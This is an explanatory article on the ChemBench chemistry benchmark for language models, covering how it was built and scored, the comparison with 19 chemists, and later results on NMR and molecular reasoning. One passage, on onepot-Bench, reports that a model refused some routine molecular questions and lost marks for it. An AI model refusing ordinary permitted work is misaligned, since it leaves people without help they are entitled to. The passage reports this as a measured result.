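# ChemBench: how language models compared with human chemists

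## What ChemBench asks and how it scores answers

ChemBench is a set of 2,788 chemistry questions, with software that puts them to large language models and scores the answers. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Researchers use benchmarks like ChemBench, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, to compare systems. Adrian Mirza, Kevin Jablonka and their co-authors released ChemBench as a preprint in April 2024 and published the journal version in *Nature Chemistry* in May 2025. To compare the models with chemists as well as with one another, they also had 19 chemists answer questions from a smaller subset.

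### Why the group built it

Before ChemBench, Jablonka had been fine-tuning language models (training them further on a narrow set of examples) to predict chemical properties. He and Michael Pieler had also started ChemNLP, an open project to train general-purpose models for chemistry. In *Behind the ChemBench Paper*, Jablonka recalls looking for a way to test such a model and finding nothing suitable. Developers can't test a general model on every possible task, so they have to decide which tasks matter.

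Existing tests covered little chemistry. Only two of the 204 tasks in BIG-bench, a large public collection for language models, concerned chemistry, according to *A Benchmark Resource for Chemistry-Focused LLM Evaluation*, Hunter Heidenreich's reading notes on the ChemBench paper. Another collection, the LM Eval Harness, had none. Developers of chemical models often fell back on tables of molecules and their properties, such as MoleculeNet, which test only whether a model can predict those properties. Some earlier chemistry benchmarks drew on university entrance exams or text mining. Heidenreich writes that they never caught on because they could not handle closed or tool-using systems, covered too few topics and skills, or lacked a check by experts. An older project page, *chem bench*, from LamaLab, Jablonka's group at the University of Jena, gives the shortage of chemistry tasks in BIG-bench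 as the reason for the project.

The question collection began with conversations between Jablonka and Philippe Schwaller, later a co-author. Jablonka had just finished his PhD and started his own research group, whose members gathered and reviewed questions daily. He had expected the work to take weeks, but it took months.

Even with the questions in hand, Jablonka could not say whether 20% or 80% correct would be a good result, so he needed people's scores on the same questions as a baseline. He worked in a chemistry department and had plenty of candidates nearby, but the question files stored molecules as SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule's structure as a line of characters. Ethanol, for example, is CCO, which stands for two carbons and an oxygen, with the hydrogens left implicit. Most chemists do not find this intuitive, so the group built a website that draws the molecules. The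 chemists and the models therefore did not get quite the same questions, since the chemists saw drawings and the models got SMILES strings.

Jablonka also had a paid tie to OpenAI, one of the companies whose models ChemBench ranks. *General purpose models for the chemical sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2025), a review from his group, discloses that he was a paid contractor in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Network, whose members probe models for weaknesses. ChemBench marks answers automatically, and its questions and code are public, so anyone can rerun the comparison. This leaves little room for the tie to affect a score, but it is less of a safeguard for the choice of questions, which required the group's judgement.

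### The questions

The group compiled 1,039 of the questions by hand, writing some and taking the others from university exams, chemistry olympiads and textbooks. It generated the other 1,749, about 63%, semi-automatically from chemical databases. According to Heidenreich, these cover hazard pictograms and hazard statements, allowed daily intakes, numbers of peaks in NMR spectra, electron counts, oxidation states, point groups (classes of molecular symmetry), and conversions between SMILES and IUPAC names (the systematic names of compounds). A database can supply the same question for many compounds, so such questions are easy to produce, but an average over the whole corpus depends heavily on a few question types.

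Descriptions of the corpus do not always reflect this mix. In their overview of chemistry benchmarks, Alampara and colleagues list ChemBench as manually curated. *ChemExplain* (2026), which introduces a newer chemistry benchmark, calls it semi-automatic, which fits the counts better. In the University of Jena's press release, *Artificial intelligence in modern chemistry*, Körner describes the questions as based on typical chemistry curricula. That seems right for the exam and textbook questions, but less so for questions about a compound's allowed daily intake.

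The version of the corpus described on the *ChemBench* page of Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of AI tests, has nine topics: general, inorganic, organic, physical, analytical and technical chemistry; materials science; toxicity and safety; and chemical preference. Chemical preference questions are about which of two molecules a chemist would favour at an early stage of screening. Heidenreich gives 1,000 such pairs, sampled from a dataset of more than 5,000. Inspect Evals counts 2,786 questions in total, because the public copy no longer has two duplicates. If all 1,000 pairs are in the corpus, this topic makes up over a third of it.

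Each question is also labeled by difficulty and by the skills it needs, which are knowledge, reasoning, calculation, intuition, or some combination. Heidenreich describes two difficulty levels, basic and advanced, while Alampara and colleagues use three, adding a middle level.

The corpus has 2,544 multiple-choice questions and 244 open-ended ones. The group's documented code parses every answer to an open-ended question as a number, so a model may have to calculate a molar mass, but it is never scored on proposing a synthesis or defending a mechanism.

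Running thousands of questions through a commercial model costs money. Heidenreich cites more than $10,000 for a single run of HELM, another broad benchmark. The group therefore selected ChemBench-Mini, a 236-question subset that balances topics and skills, for routine use. A random subset of that size would have reproduced the full corpus's tilt towards database questions. The group also used ChemBench-Mini for the comparison with chemists, so the headline result is based on about 8% of the corpus.

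### From question to mark

Suppose a question asks which of these four statements about ethanol are true: (A) it contains a hydroxyl group, (B) it contains a carbonyl group, (C) it mixes with water in any proportion, (D) it contains nitrogen. A and C are correct. LamaLab's *API Reference*, the documentation of the ChemBench software, describes how answers to such a question are scored. LamaLab has kept extending the software, so details may differ from the version used for the published scores.

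1. **The prompt.** The stored question holds the string CCO between two tags that mark it as SMILES. Equations, units and reactions have tags of their own. A few models, such as Galactica, process scientific notation in a special way and can make use of the tags; for other models the software strips them by default. It then letters the options and tells the model to put its final answer between a pair of answer tags.

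2. **The reply.** The model returns ordinary text. According to Heidenreich, the group ran all models at temperature zero, a setting at which a model always picks the most probable next piece of text. This removes most of the randomness between runs.

3. **The refusal check.** The software looks for signs that the model declined to answer, using a list of phrases and a small trained classifier. It can ask again if the user has allowed retries, and it does not try to extract an answer from a refusal. The phrase list is broad: it includes "Unfortunately," and "I do not", either of which could turn up in a genuine answer.

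4. **The extraction.** Pattern matching finds the answer tags and takes the letters between them. If the model forgot the tags and simply wrote that the first and third statements hold, the pattern fails, and the software passes the reply and the four options to a second LLM, which picks out the letters. For a numerical question there is a step in between, which turns number words such as "three" into digits. The second LLM was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, itself one of the models under test. It does not see which options are correct, so its job is closer to copying than to judging.

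5. **The mark.** The software compares the extracted letters with the key, option by option. A reply of A and C earns 1. A reply of A alone earns 0, the same as a reply of B and D. A numerical answer must fall within 1% of the true value unless the question sets its own tolerance, so for a true value of 50 anything between 49.5 and 50.5 passes. (Read literally, the 1% rule rejects even a correct answer when the true value is zero or negative, so those questions need a tolerance of their own.)

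The choice of all-or-nothing marking in the last step affects the results. A partial-credit rule would give the reply "A" some credit because it agrees with the key on three of the four options. Alampara and colleagues scored ChemBench's multiple-choice questions under several such rules and also varied the weight of each difficulty level. The order of the models changed with the rule, and sometimes with the weighting alone. A small gap between two models on the ChemBench leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that one is better at chemistry than the other. A large gap is harder to attribute to the scoring method.

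ChemBench scores the text that a model returns, whereas some other benchmarks use the probabilities that a model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D. Using probabilities avoids the need to parse a reply, but many companies that sell access to closed models do not expose them. They also make little sense for a system that searches the literature, reads the results and then writes an answer over several steps. Any system that returns text can take ChemBench, so the group could give the same questions to GPT-4, to an open model such as Llama 3.1, and to PaperQA2, an LLM-based system that searches scientific papers.

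The score depends partly on how the software parses answers. If it misreads a correct answer, the result looks the same as a chemistry error, so a model that follows formatting instructions badly may lose marks. The LLM fallback reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Inspect Evals runs the same questions with its own answer patterns, so its scores may not match the group's exactly.

Because the questions are published with their answers, later models may have been trained on them. The files contain a canary string, a distinctive sequence of characters that lets developers find the benchmark in their training text and remove it, but this only works if they search for the string.

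### Two versions, and other benchmarks with the same name

Mirza and colleagues reported more than 7,000 question-answer pairs in the abstract of their 2024 preprint, but more than 2,700 in the abstract of the 2025 journal version. Scores from the two versions are therefore based on different sets of questions, and a difference between them doesn't necessarily reflect a change in the models.

The title also changed. The preprint was titled "Are large language models superhuman chemists?", while the journal article has a drier title that describes a framework for comparing the models' knowledge and reasoning with the expertise of chemists and no longer suggests an answer. But Jablonka still calls the leading models "superhuman" on these tests, and Inspect Evals still lists the benchmark under the preprint's title.

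The software now handles images too. *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research* (Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a companion benchmark, MaCBench, with 1,153 questions on material such as spectra, plots and photographs of laboratory equipment. Its scores are separate from ChemBench's.

At least two unrelated benchmarks are also called ChemBench. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) built one, described in *ChemLLM*, to test their own chemistry model. It has 4,100 multiple-choice questions, each with a single right answer, on nine tasks such as predicting a reaction's product or yield. It is easy to confuse with the Jena benchmark because both date from 2024, have nine parts and have published results for GPT-4. *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Chemistry* (2025) calls it ChemBench4K, which helps distinguish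 the two.

The other benchmark that shares the name, from *LLMs as Lab Engineers* (Chen, Monshizadeh and colleagues, July 2026), tests whether models can give practical advice on running instruments that couple liquid or gas chromatography to mass spectrometry. The tasks include checking that an instrument is ready, developing a method and troubleshooting. Chen and colleagues rate the advice on six dimensions, including correctness, feasibility and the risk of misinformation, so their results are not comparable with a percentage of right answers.

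## Did the models beat the chemists?

On ChemBench-Mini, the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, answered nearly twice as many questions correctly as the best of the 19 chemists. Many other models scored above the chemists' average, but this is a much weaker result. A model can beat the average and still score below several chemists, so many of these models may have ranked somewhere in the middle of the group.

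The models date from 2024 or earlier. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model (an LLM trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers), in September 2024. The first version of the preprint came too early to include the headline result, but LLMs were already ahead by then. *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions*, a Chemistry World news report on the preprint, says they led in every topic and raises the question of whether that makes them better chemists.

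### The people and their scores

Jablonka's group invited colleagues to take part and excluded anyone with less than two years of experience in chemistry. Heidenreich's reading notes list 16 participants: 13 PhD students with master's degrees, two researchers past the postdoc stage and one person with a bachelor's degree. The notes do not account for the other three.

For some of the questions, the volunteers could search the web and use ChemDraw, a program for drawing molecules, but they could not consult an LLM or another person. The models had no outside help, according to Körner, so the people had the advantage in tools. The group also tested two AI agents with external tools, and both did worse than the best models without tools.

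Nobody can score above 100%, so if o1-preview nearly doubled the best chemist's score, that chemist got at most a little over half the questions right. The real figure is probably lower. *A Cloud-based Multi-Agentic Workflow for Science* (Acharya, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites 64% for o1 on the full corpus. If o1-preview did about that well on the subset, the best chemist got roughly a third of it right.

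The harsh all-or-nothing marking helps to explain why the chemists scored only a third, which seems low for professionals. Some questions also ask for facts that chemists normally look up. The models faced the same marking, so it doesn't explain why they scored higher.

### "Superhuman", and what the group concluded

Jablonka uses "superhuman" to describe how the models did on a set of questions, not how they would do a chemist's job. In *Behind the ChemBench Paper*, he writes that as the head of a research group, he would try everything to recruit a student who did twice as well as everyone else on exams, so perhaps chemists should be as eager to bring these models into their research. He also concludes that if models do so well on the exams students take, teachers need to reconsider what those exams test.

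The recruiting comparison is weaker than it looks. A high exam score is a good reason to hire a student because people who do well on exams also tend to be better at planning an experiment or noticing that a result looks wrong. We know this from long experience with people, but nobody had established the same link for language models in 2024. Jablonka's advice may still be right, since a research group can easily try a model and drop it if it doesn't help.

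His point about exams doesn't depend on how the models compared with the 19 chemists. If a student can get a passing answer from a model at home, a teacher learns little from a take-home exam, whether or not the model also outscores PhD students. Teachers can still find out what a student knows with a supervised exam. Heidenreich summarises the group's view as being that memorising and routine problem-solving are becoming less valuable, while critical reasoning and checking what models produce are becoming more so. But checking a model's answer takes some chemistry knowledge, and ChemBench doesn't measure how much of it a student can safely skip learning.

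The third conclusion, as Jablonka puts it in Körner's press release, is that AI should support chemists and not replace them. The models' weaknesses, such as highly confident wrong answers about NMR spectra, are a reason not to replace chemists. The evidence for the supporting role is weaker, because the volunteers were not allowed to use LLMs and so the study did not measure how much a chemist gains from working with one.

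### How much could be chance?

A score on ChemBench-Mini depends partly on which 236 questions were included. For a true success rate p and n questions, the standard error of the score is √(p(1−p)/n). At a success rate of 50%, this is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 236), or about 3.3 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends about 6.4 points either way.

The standard error of the difference between two scores is about 4.6 points if their errors are independent. They probably aren't, because everyone answered the same questions and a hard question tends to lower both scores, so the true figure is likely smaller. Doubling the best chemist's score means a gap of perhaps 30 points, which this kind of chance can't plausibly explain. But a model that finished three points above the chemists' average could easily lose its lead on another 236 questions.

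The standard error formula assumes that the questions were drawn at random from a large pool of similar ones. The group instead chose them for balance, from a pool that depended on which exams and databases it used. Another group could have built an equally reasonable benchmark with more questions on, say, planning a synthesis, and might have found a larger or smaller gap. A standard error calculated from these 236 answers doesn't account for that choice.

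It doesn't cover the choice of people either. Suppose the chemists' individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of 19 such scores would then have a standard error of 10/√19, or about 2.3 points, on top of the error from the questions. This calculation assumes the volunteers were a random sample of chemists, but they were colleagues who agreed to help. The "best human" score also depends on the sample's size, because the best of 190 chemists would probably score higher than the best of 19, while the average would not tend to rise.

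### Were these the right chemists?

The most common complaint about the baseline is that the volunteers were few and junior. The university's press release calls them experienced experts, but most were PhD students. An anonymous commenter on an online forum compared using them as the baseline to judging programming expertise by testing programmers with less than five years' experience.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Most of this information is public for ChemBench, so readers can see how junior the group was. More senior chemists might not have done better, though. Many of the questions come from exams and textbooks, and PhD students have usually taken such exams more recently than professors.

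The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a more senior baseline on a different test, a private set of over 280 open-ended chemistry questions. PhD holders, or professionals with equivalent experience, scored 48%. The institute compared them with models released up to October 2025 and concluded that models now outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology. The evidence is less clear for chemistry, because the reported lead of up to 60% is for biology and the report describes chemistry as "quickly catching up".

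Undergraduates effectively tied with the best model on SUPERChem, a 500-question benchmark built by Peking University (2025), which 174 undergraduates helped to set a human baseline for. Second-year chemistry majors scored 40.3%, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scored 38.5%. That gap is smaller than the standard error of the model's score, which is about 2.2 points.

GPT-5 came out about a year after o1-preview, and models are unlikely to have become worse at chemistry in that time. If GPT-5 only matched second-year students, the reason must be mostly differences in the tests and the people who took them. The students took a closed-book test in a subject they were studying at the time, in a very selective department. According to Peking University, the questions came from non-public exams and adapted scientific literature, to stop models from relying on memorised answers. Some of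 the exams and textbooks behind ChemBench, by contrast, may well have been in the models' training text. The university concluded that the models "have not yet surpassed trained human expertise". That is a fair reading of a tie with second-year students in 2025, but OpenAI has released several stronger models since.

Seniority probably matters less than how well the questions match people's recent work, so a better objection is that the group quizzed specialists across all of chemistry. Another anonymous forum commenter pointed out that nobody expects a cardiologist to know much neurology. A polymer chemist may not have thought about point groups since a second-year course, and may never have needed to know a pesticide's allowed daily intake.

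*ChemExplain* gives some idea of how much answering questions outside their own field lowers chemists' scores. Eight chemists answered the same 600 questions and averaged 73.3%, but one of them scored 94.1% within his own field. The 21-point difference is only a rough guide, because it comes from one person on a different test. Adding it to the best ChemBench volunteer's score would raise that score from about a third to a little over half, which is still below o1-preview's.

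A model can score higher than a typical chemist and still miss questions that most chemists answer correctly. GPT-5.4 made 140 errors, and on 125 of those questions at least five of the eight chemists had the right answer. A majority vote among the chemists would have corrected almost 90% of the model's mistakes, but it would also have introduced some where most of the chemists were wrong and the model was right.

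Whether the specialist objection succeeds depends on what the comparison is for. ChemBench-Mini is a reasonable test for someone deciding whether to ask a model or a nearby colleague about a question outside their own field, because it compares the two across the whole subject. Finding out whether models have overtaken the profession would require a different study, in which each question goes to a person who works on that topic.

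### Later scores on ChemBench

Acharya and colleagues tested an AI agent system, built on o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 2,786 questions. The question count and the nine topics match the public copy of the Jena benchmark. They report that the system answered 61% of the questions correctly, close to the 64% they cite for o1.

That 61% probably overstates the system's performance. The system completed only 90.5% of the questions. In general chemistry, it completed 87.2% but was scored as correct on 93%, which is possible only if the 93% is a share of the questions it completed. If the overall score was calculated the same way, the system got about 55% of all the questions right, and the gap to o1 is about nine points instead of three.

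Their breakdown by topic also shows large differences that the overall score leaves out. The system scored 74% or more in six of the nine topics, but 59% in analytical chemistry, 56% in chemical preference and 42% in toxicity and safety. These three topics have so many questions that they pull the total down to 61%. *ChemInsight* (2026) similarly criticizes existing chemistry benchmarks, including ChemBench, for typically reporting a single number. It groups its own 203 questions into 50 bundles. One score counts correct answers, and another measures how far a model gets through a multi-step task.

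*Intern-S1* (2025), the report on a science model from Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists much higher scores, with 83.4% for Intern-S1, 83.3% for Grok-4, 82.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 81.6% for OpenAI's o3. The report cites the Jena paper and gives the same count of 2,788 questions, so it appears to use the same ChemBench.

These scores are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on a good home computer, gets 61.1% in the same report, close to o1's 64%. A 2025 model could score that high, but together with the jump from 64% to over 80%, the result suggests that something besides the models changed. The team used general-purpose testing software instead of the ChemBench group's own, so the marking may have been more lenient. It may even have run another benchmark with the same name. The report's scores can be compared with each other, but the difference between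 64% and 83% isn't a reliable measure of a year's progress.

Neither report tested any new chemists, so a claim that a 2025 or 2026 model beats chemists on ChemBench still relies on a comparison with the same 19 volunteers.

### Exam answers and laboratory judgement

The most important objection for working chemists is that good exam answers don't make a good researcher. An anonymous forum commenter who claimed to be a chemist argued that much of a chemist's skill is intuition gained in the lab, and that it would be better to ask a model why a particular solution has turned pink.

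Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) ran a similar test in *onepot-Bench 0*, giving 13 models from six providers two kinds of task. They work for Onepot AI, a company building an automated chemistry laboratory. The first task was 800 questions about single molecules written as SMILES, such as how many rings a molecule has or what it weighs. The models did well on these. The top score was 96.4%, from Claude Fable 5 with Claude Opus 5 answering the questions that Fable 5 refused. Fable 5 scored 87.5% when refusals were counted as wrong.

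The second kind used results from the company's own laboratory, which no model could have seen in training. For each of eight common reaction types, Wang and colleagues took 40 reactions that had worked and 40 that had failed. A model had to predict whether the intended product had formed, given the starting materials and the conditions, including the catalyst, solvent, temperature and time. The best models did only modestly better than guessing. More reasoning effort did not significantly help, and most models outside the Claude family predicted success too often.

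A logistic regression, a simple statistical method that estimates a reaction's probability of success from a few of its features, beat every language model on seven of the eight reaction types. Claude Opus 5 did best on the eighth. The regression had an advantage because Wang and colleagues trained it on the company's internal data, so it could learn how reactions tend to go in that laboratory. But a chemist who had worked there for a year would have that advantage too, and such experience is a large part of what people mean by laboratory judgement.

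In a third test, each model saw 95 pairs of Suzuki–Miyaura couplings (a widely used way to join two carbon fragments). The two reactions in each pair differed only in the catalyst, and the model had to pick the one that worked. No model did significantly better than chance, but with so few pairs, a 95% interval around 50% extends about 10 points in each direction, so modest skill could have gone undetected.

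These results support the objection, since models that were nearly perfect on the exam-like questions were poor at predicting real outcomes. But they don't show that chemists would do better, because Wang and colleagues compared the models with a regression and with chance, not with people. Picking the better of two catalysts from a written description may be hard for anyone who hasn't run the reaction.

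Models have sometimes beaten experts on laboratory questions. The UK AI Security Institute found the best models up to 90% better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot laboratory experiments. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that models only know textbooks, but troubleshooting is a different skill from predicting whether a reaction will work. A useful troubleshooting answer can list several likely causes, and the person running the experiment then finds out which one is right.

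OpenAI's own test shows a similar split between reading chemistry and making decisions with it. *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* (OpenAI, November 2026) introduced MedChemBench, which covers reading molecular structures, interpreting results and choosing which compounds to test next. Its 99 questions come from 117 papers and patents, according to IT之家's *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026), a Chinese news report. GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available points overall and 95.4% on molecular structure, but only about half on choosing compounds and on predicting numerical properties. OpenAI cautions that the results don't show whether a model can discover new drugs or improve decisions in the laboratory.

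## Reading molecular structures and judging molecules

Although o1-preview nearly doubled the best chemist's overall score, it correctly answered only 22% of the questions about how many signals a molecule gives in a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum. Chemists routinely use these spectra to check what they have made. Many models also did no better than chance at picking which of two molecules a chemist would prefer.

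### Counting NMR signals

An NMR spectrometer places a sample in a strong magnetic field and measures the radio frequencies at which its atomic nuclei respond. A proton spectrum shows these frequencies for the hydrogen nuclei. A hydrogen's frequency depends on its surroundings, so hydrogens with identical surroundings share one signal. To find the number of signals, a chemist counts the sets of hydrogens that the molecule's symmetry makes equivalent.

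The formula alone doesn't give the answer. For example, all three xylenes have the formula C8H10. All three are benzene rings with two methyl groups (each a carbon with three hydrogens), and they differ only in where the second methyl group sits relative to the first.

| Molecule | SMILES | Sets of equivalent hydrogens | Proton signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| para-xylene | Cc1ccc(C)cc1 | 6 methyl; 4 ring | 2 |
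| ortho-xylene | Cc1ccccc1C | 6 methyl; 2 ring, next to a methyl group; 2 ring, farther away | 3 |
| meta-xylene | Cc1cccc(C)c1 | 6 methyl; 1 ring, between the methyl groups; 2 ring, next to one methyl group; 1 ring, on the far side | 4 |

In para-xylene the methyl groups sit at opposite ends of the ring, and reflections can map any ring hydrogen onto any other, so all four share one signal. Ortho-xylene has a single mirror line across the ring, which runs between the atoms and pairs up the four ring hydrogens, giving two ring signals. In meta-xylene the mirror line runs through two of the ring hydrogens, which each give their own signal. The other two are mirror images and share a signal, so there are three in total.

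Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) reprint one of ChemBench's questions of this type in *SciEvalKit*, a toolkit for testing models on science. The question gives the SMILES string OCC1=CNC(=O)C1=O and asks how many peaks are in the proton spectrum. The correct answer is 4, one each for the OH, CH2, CH and NH hydrogens, and Gemini 3 Pro got it right.

The wording allows other answers. Neighbouring hydrogens can split a signal into several peaks, so ethanol has three signals but eight peaks in a typical textbook spectrum. The question also doesn't specify a solvent. In heavy water, deuterium replaces the OH and NH hydrogens and their signals disappear, which would leave ethanol with two. A model that answered 2 would have a defensible reason but score zero. The same ambiguity could lower a chemist's score, so it doesn't explain why models would do worse than people, but 22% may understate the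 models' ability.

### A string or a drawing

The chemists had an advantage on these questions because they saw drawings instead of SMILES strings. A drawing of para-xylene shows its symmetry at a glance, whereas someone reading the string first has to join the two atoms labelled 1 to close the ring, then work out which positions match. Moving "(C)" one character to the right in the string turns para-xylene into meta-xylene and doubles the number of signals.

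Some models struggled with much simpler tasks than finding symmetry. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025) introduced ChemIQ, an Oxford benchmark of 816 questions about organic molecules. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, counted the carbon atoms in a SMILES string correctly only 4% of the time. The reasoning model o3-mini was correct between 70% and 92% of the time, depending on how much reasoning it did.

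In *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models*, the same three researchers later measured how much the notation matters (Runcie, Imrie and Deane, 2026). When GPT-5 had to count the bonds on the shortest path between two halogen atoms, it got 98.5% right from an explicit list of atoms and bonds, 92.2% from SMILES and 82.7% from systematic names. It also wrote about 1.8 times as much text with SMILES as with the list, probably because it had to reconstruct the molecule first. The gap between the list and SMILES was far wider when GPT-5 had to write a molecule that met a set of constraints. It got 95.3% right with the list and 64.0% with SMILES.

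A list of bonds isn't a drawing, but these results make it likely that the notation held the models back on ChemBench. The 22% therefore reflects two skills, reading a string and finding symmetry, and a model that lacks either could fail. The figure is relevant to someone who wants to paste a SMILES string into a chatbot, which needs both skills, but it is weaker evidence that models don't understand symmetry. The notation also can't explain the models' overall lead over the chemists, because it put the models at a disadvantage.

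### Reasoning or recall?

The ChemBench group also looked at whether accuracy varied with the complexity of the molecules and found no correlation. If the models were reasoning about structure, accuracy should fall for larger molecules, because they take more steps to reason through and each step can go wrong. The group therefore suggested that the models may rely instead on a molecule's similarity to their training data.

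This inference is weak for signal counting, because a complex molecule can be an easy case. Mesitylene, a benzene ring with three evenly spaced methyl groups, is larger than toluene, which has only one, but it gives two proton signals to toluene's four. Accuracy was also only 22%, which left little room for it to fall as complexity increased. A model relying on recall should also do worse on complex molecules, since simple, common ones appear more often in training text. The missing correlation is therefore at most weak evidence for recall over reasoning.

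A better test is to rewrite the SMILES string. The same molecule can have many valid strings, depending on where the writer starts and which way they go round the rings, and a model that works out the structure should give the same answer for all of them. *MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026) tried this on 38 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 5,111 questions about 849 molecules with answers that software can calculate exactly. The best model scored 47.5%, and all of the top ten did worse on rewritten strings.

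Accuracy in *MolecularIQ* did fall as molecules became more complex, which is evidence of reasoning if one follows the ChemBench group's logic. Bartmann and colleagues also paired counting questions with questions asking the model to identify the atoms it had counted. A model might remember that a molecule has three rings, but listing the right atoms from memory is harder, especially by their positions in an unfamiliar string. The best model's accuracy was only slightly lower on the identification questions (42.5%) than on the counting questions (46.8%), so most of its correct counts probably came from finding the right atoms.

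A model may do worse on rewritten strings because it learned to read strings in the usual order, even if it hasn't memorised facts about the molecules. It may also be using a shortcut. On ChemIQ's version of the shortest-path task, o3-mini's performance fell by about 40% when Runcie and colleagues scrambled the atom order. The standard strings always began at one of the two marked atoms, so a model could often infer the distance from the position of the other, without remembering the molecule or tracing its bonds.

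The ChemIQ researchers give other reasons to doubt that the models memorised the answers. They generated the questions with software, so the models are unlikely to have seen them. They also asked models to write systematic names for molecules, and the models' correct answers usually differed from the preferred names listed in databases. A model reciting a database entry would have given the preferred name.

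In *MolP2SBench*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models used the data they were given or relied on recall. They hid part of a molecule and offered two to four candidates for the missing piece, along with data calculated for the correct one. They then replaced these data with those for another candidate. A model that picks the most familiar molecule would not change its answer. With proton NMR peaks, GPT-6 Astra switched to the matching candidate on 77% of the questions it had first answered correctly, Claude Opus 5 on 56%, and the three open-weight models on between 6% and 13%.

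One of their examples shows how a shortcut can fail. The models had to choose between an ether and an ester, using carbon NMR data calculated for the ester. Esters contain a carbonyl group (a carbon double-bonded to oxygen), whose carbon gives a distinctive signal. But that carbon was in the hidden part of the molecule, so the data did not include its signal. Claude Opus 5 chose the ether, and its explanation relied on the carbonyl signal. GPT-6 Astra noticed that the carbon was hidden and chose the ester.

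Chemistry World's report on the 2024 preprint said the models could not reliably apply chemical reasoning. Later results support this description. The stronger models do use the structures and data they are given, but they also use shortcuts that work for familiar notation and typical molecules. The newest models seem to depend less on these shortcuts, though none of the tests rules out that a model recalled the answer to a particular question.

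### From a spectrum back to a structure

ChemIQ's results look much better for the models. At their highest reasoning settings, reasoning models answered 50% to 57% of all its questions correctly, while other models answered 3% to 7%. Runcie and colleagues also asked the models to work out a molecule's structure from its molecular formula and simulated proton and carbon spectra. For molecules of up to ten atoms, not counting hydrogen, reasoning models found the correct structure in 73% to 94% of cases, and the others in 20% to 30%.

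That doesn't contradict the 22% on ChemBench, because the task runs in the opposite direction and gives the model more clues. If a model knows that a sample is one of the xylenes and that its proton spectrum has two signals, in a ratio of six hydrogens to four, only para-xylene fits. The positions of the signals and the carbon spectrum would help to confirm it. A model counting signals from a SMILES string has only the string to work from and nothing to check its answer against. The ChemIQ models were also mostly newer than o1-preview, so part of the difference may be due to improvements in the models.

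Small molecules make the task easier because few structures fit a short formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only ten of 50 larger, drug-like molecules, even with additional two-dimensional spectra that show which atoms are near one another. One of the ten had 25 non-hydrogen atoms. All the spectra were simulated, so the models did not have to deal with noise or impurities.

Experimental spectra are harder, but software tools help. *NMR Elucidation as an Agentic Search Problem, Not a Modeling Problem* (Espejo Morales, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that processes raw instrument files, proposes structures and checks them. On 15 small molecules, its first choice was right 71% of the time, compared with 67% for graduate students, a difference of less than one molecule. When each could make five guesses, the students did better, 84% to 78%. The agent's accuracy dropped to about 20% on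 34 drug-like molecules.

One of the agent's checks is similar to the ChemBench task. RDKit, a standard chemistry program, counts the distinct hydrogen and carbon environments in each proposed structure, and the agent compares the result with the spectrum. A model's weakness at counting signals matters less if the model can use such a program, as a chemist can.

The most direct evidence of progress since o1-preview comes from Anthropic's test of its own model. In the white paper *How Claude performs on NMR prediction and structure elucidation*, Kamber (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 work from structure to spectrum, as in ChemBench, with the structures given as SMILES strings. The 20 compounds came from preprints posted after the model's training cutoff, according to Anthropic's *Making Claude a chemist* (2026). The model's average error for hydrogen signals was 0.079 parts per million (ppm), well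 within the 0.20 ppm a chemist would accept. On hydrogen it was more accurate than ChemDraw and MestReNova, two programs that chemists commonly use for such predictions, and on carbon it roughly tied with MestReNova.

Kamber did not score signal counts, but it would be surprising if a model that predicts positions this well got only 22% of the counts right. Opus 4.7 also worked out structures from measured spectra, and it found eight simpler ones on all three attempts. For seven harder ones, it was also told the starting material. It solved four of these on every attempt and the other three on two attempts out of three. Anthropic reports that without the starting material, the model could keep going over the hardest structures without settling on an answer.

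Espejo Morales and colleagues also tested Opus 4.7 as a general coding agent without their specialised tools, and its first choice was right for only 24% of their 15 small molecules. Their molecules and marking differed from Kamber's, and so did the input. Kamber had copied the peak lists by hand from published papers, whereas the coding agent had to extract the peaks from raw files. Much of the difficulty may lie in turning a measurement into a clean list of peaks, which ChemBench doesn't test.

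### Objections to the questions

Runcie and colleagues made every ChemIQ question short-answer because a model can often solve a multiple-choice question by eliminating the wrong options. This concern applies to much of ChemBench, where 91% of the questions are multiple choice, although the all-or-nothing marking makes elimination harder when several options are correct. It doesn't apply to the signal-counting question above, which requires a number. However, no chemists took ChemIQ. Runcie and colleagues thought a human baseline would reveal little, because chemists find some of the tasks trivial and rarely do others.

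In *QCBench*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticise ChemBench's analytical chemistry questions as mostly "predictive" rather than "quantitative", because they involve counting or recognising patterns instead of calculating with formulas. Their own benchmark has 350 calculation problems, some taken from ChemBench and other existing tests. They describe the ChemBench questions as finding the number of hydrogen atoms from a spectrum. The example in *SciEvalKit* is a different task, sorting hydrogens by symmetry, but it involves no formula either. A low score in analytical chemistry is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can calculate a concentration from a titration. Signal counting is still a reasonable test, because chemists need that skill too.

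### Which molecule would a chemist choose?

Many models, including some that did well on the rest of ChemBench, were indistinguishable from random guessing on the chemical preference questions, which mimic early drug screening. Chemists agreed with one another reasonably well on the same questions, so there was a pattern for the models to learn.

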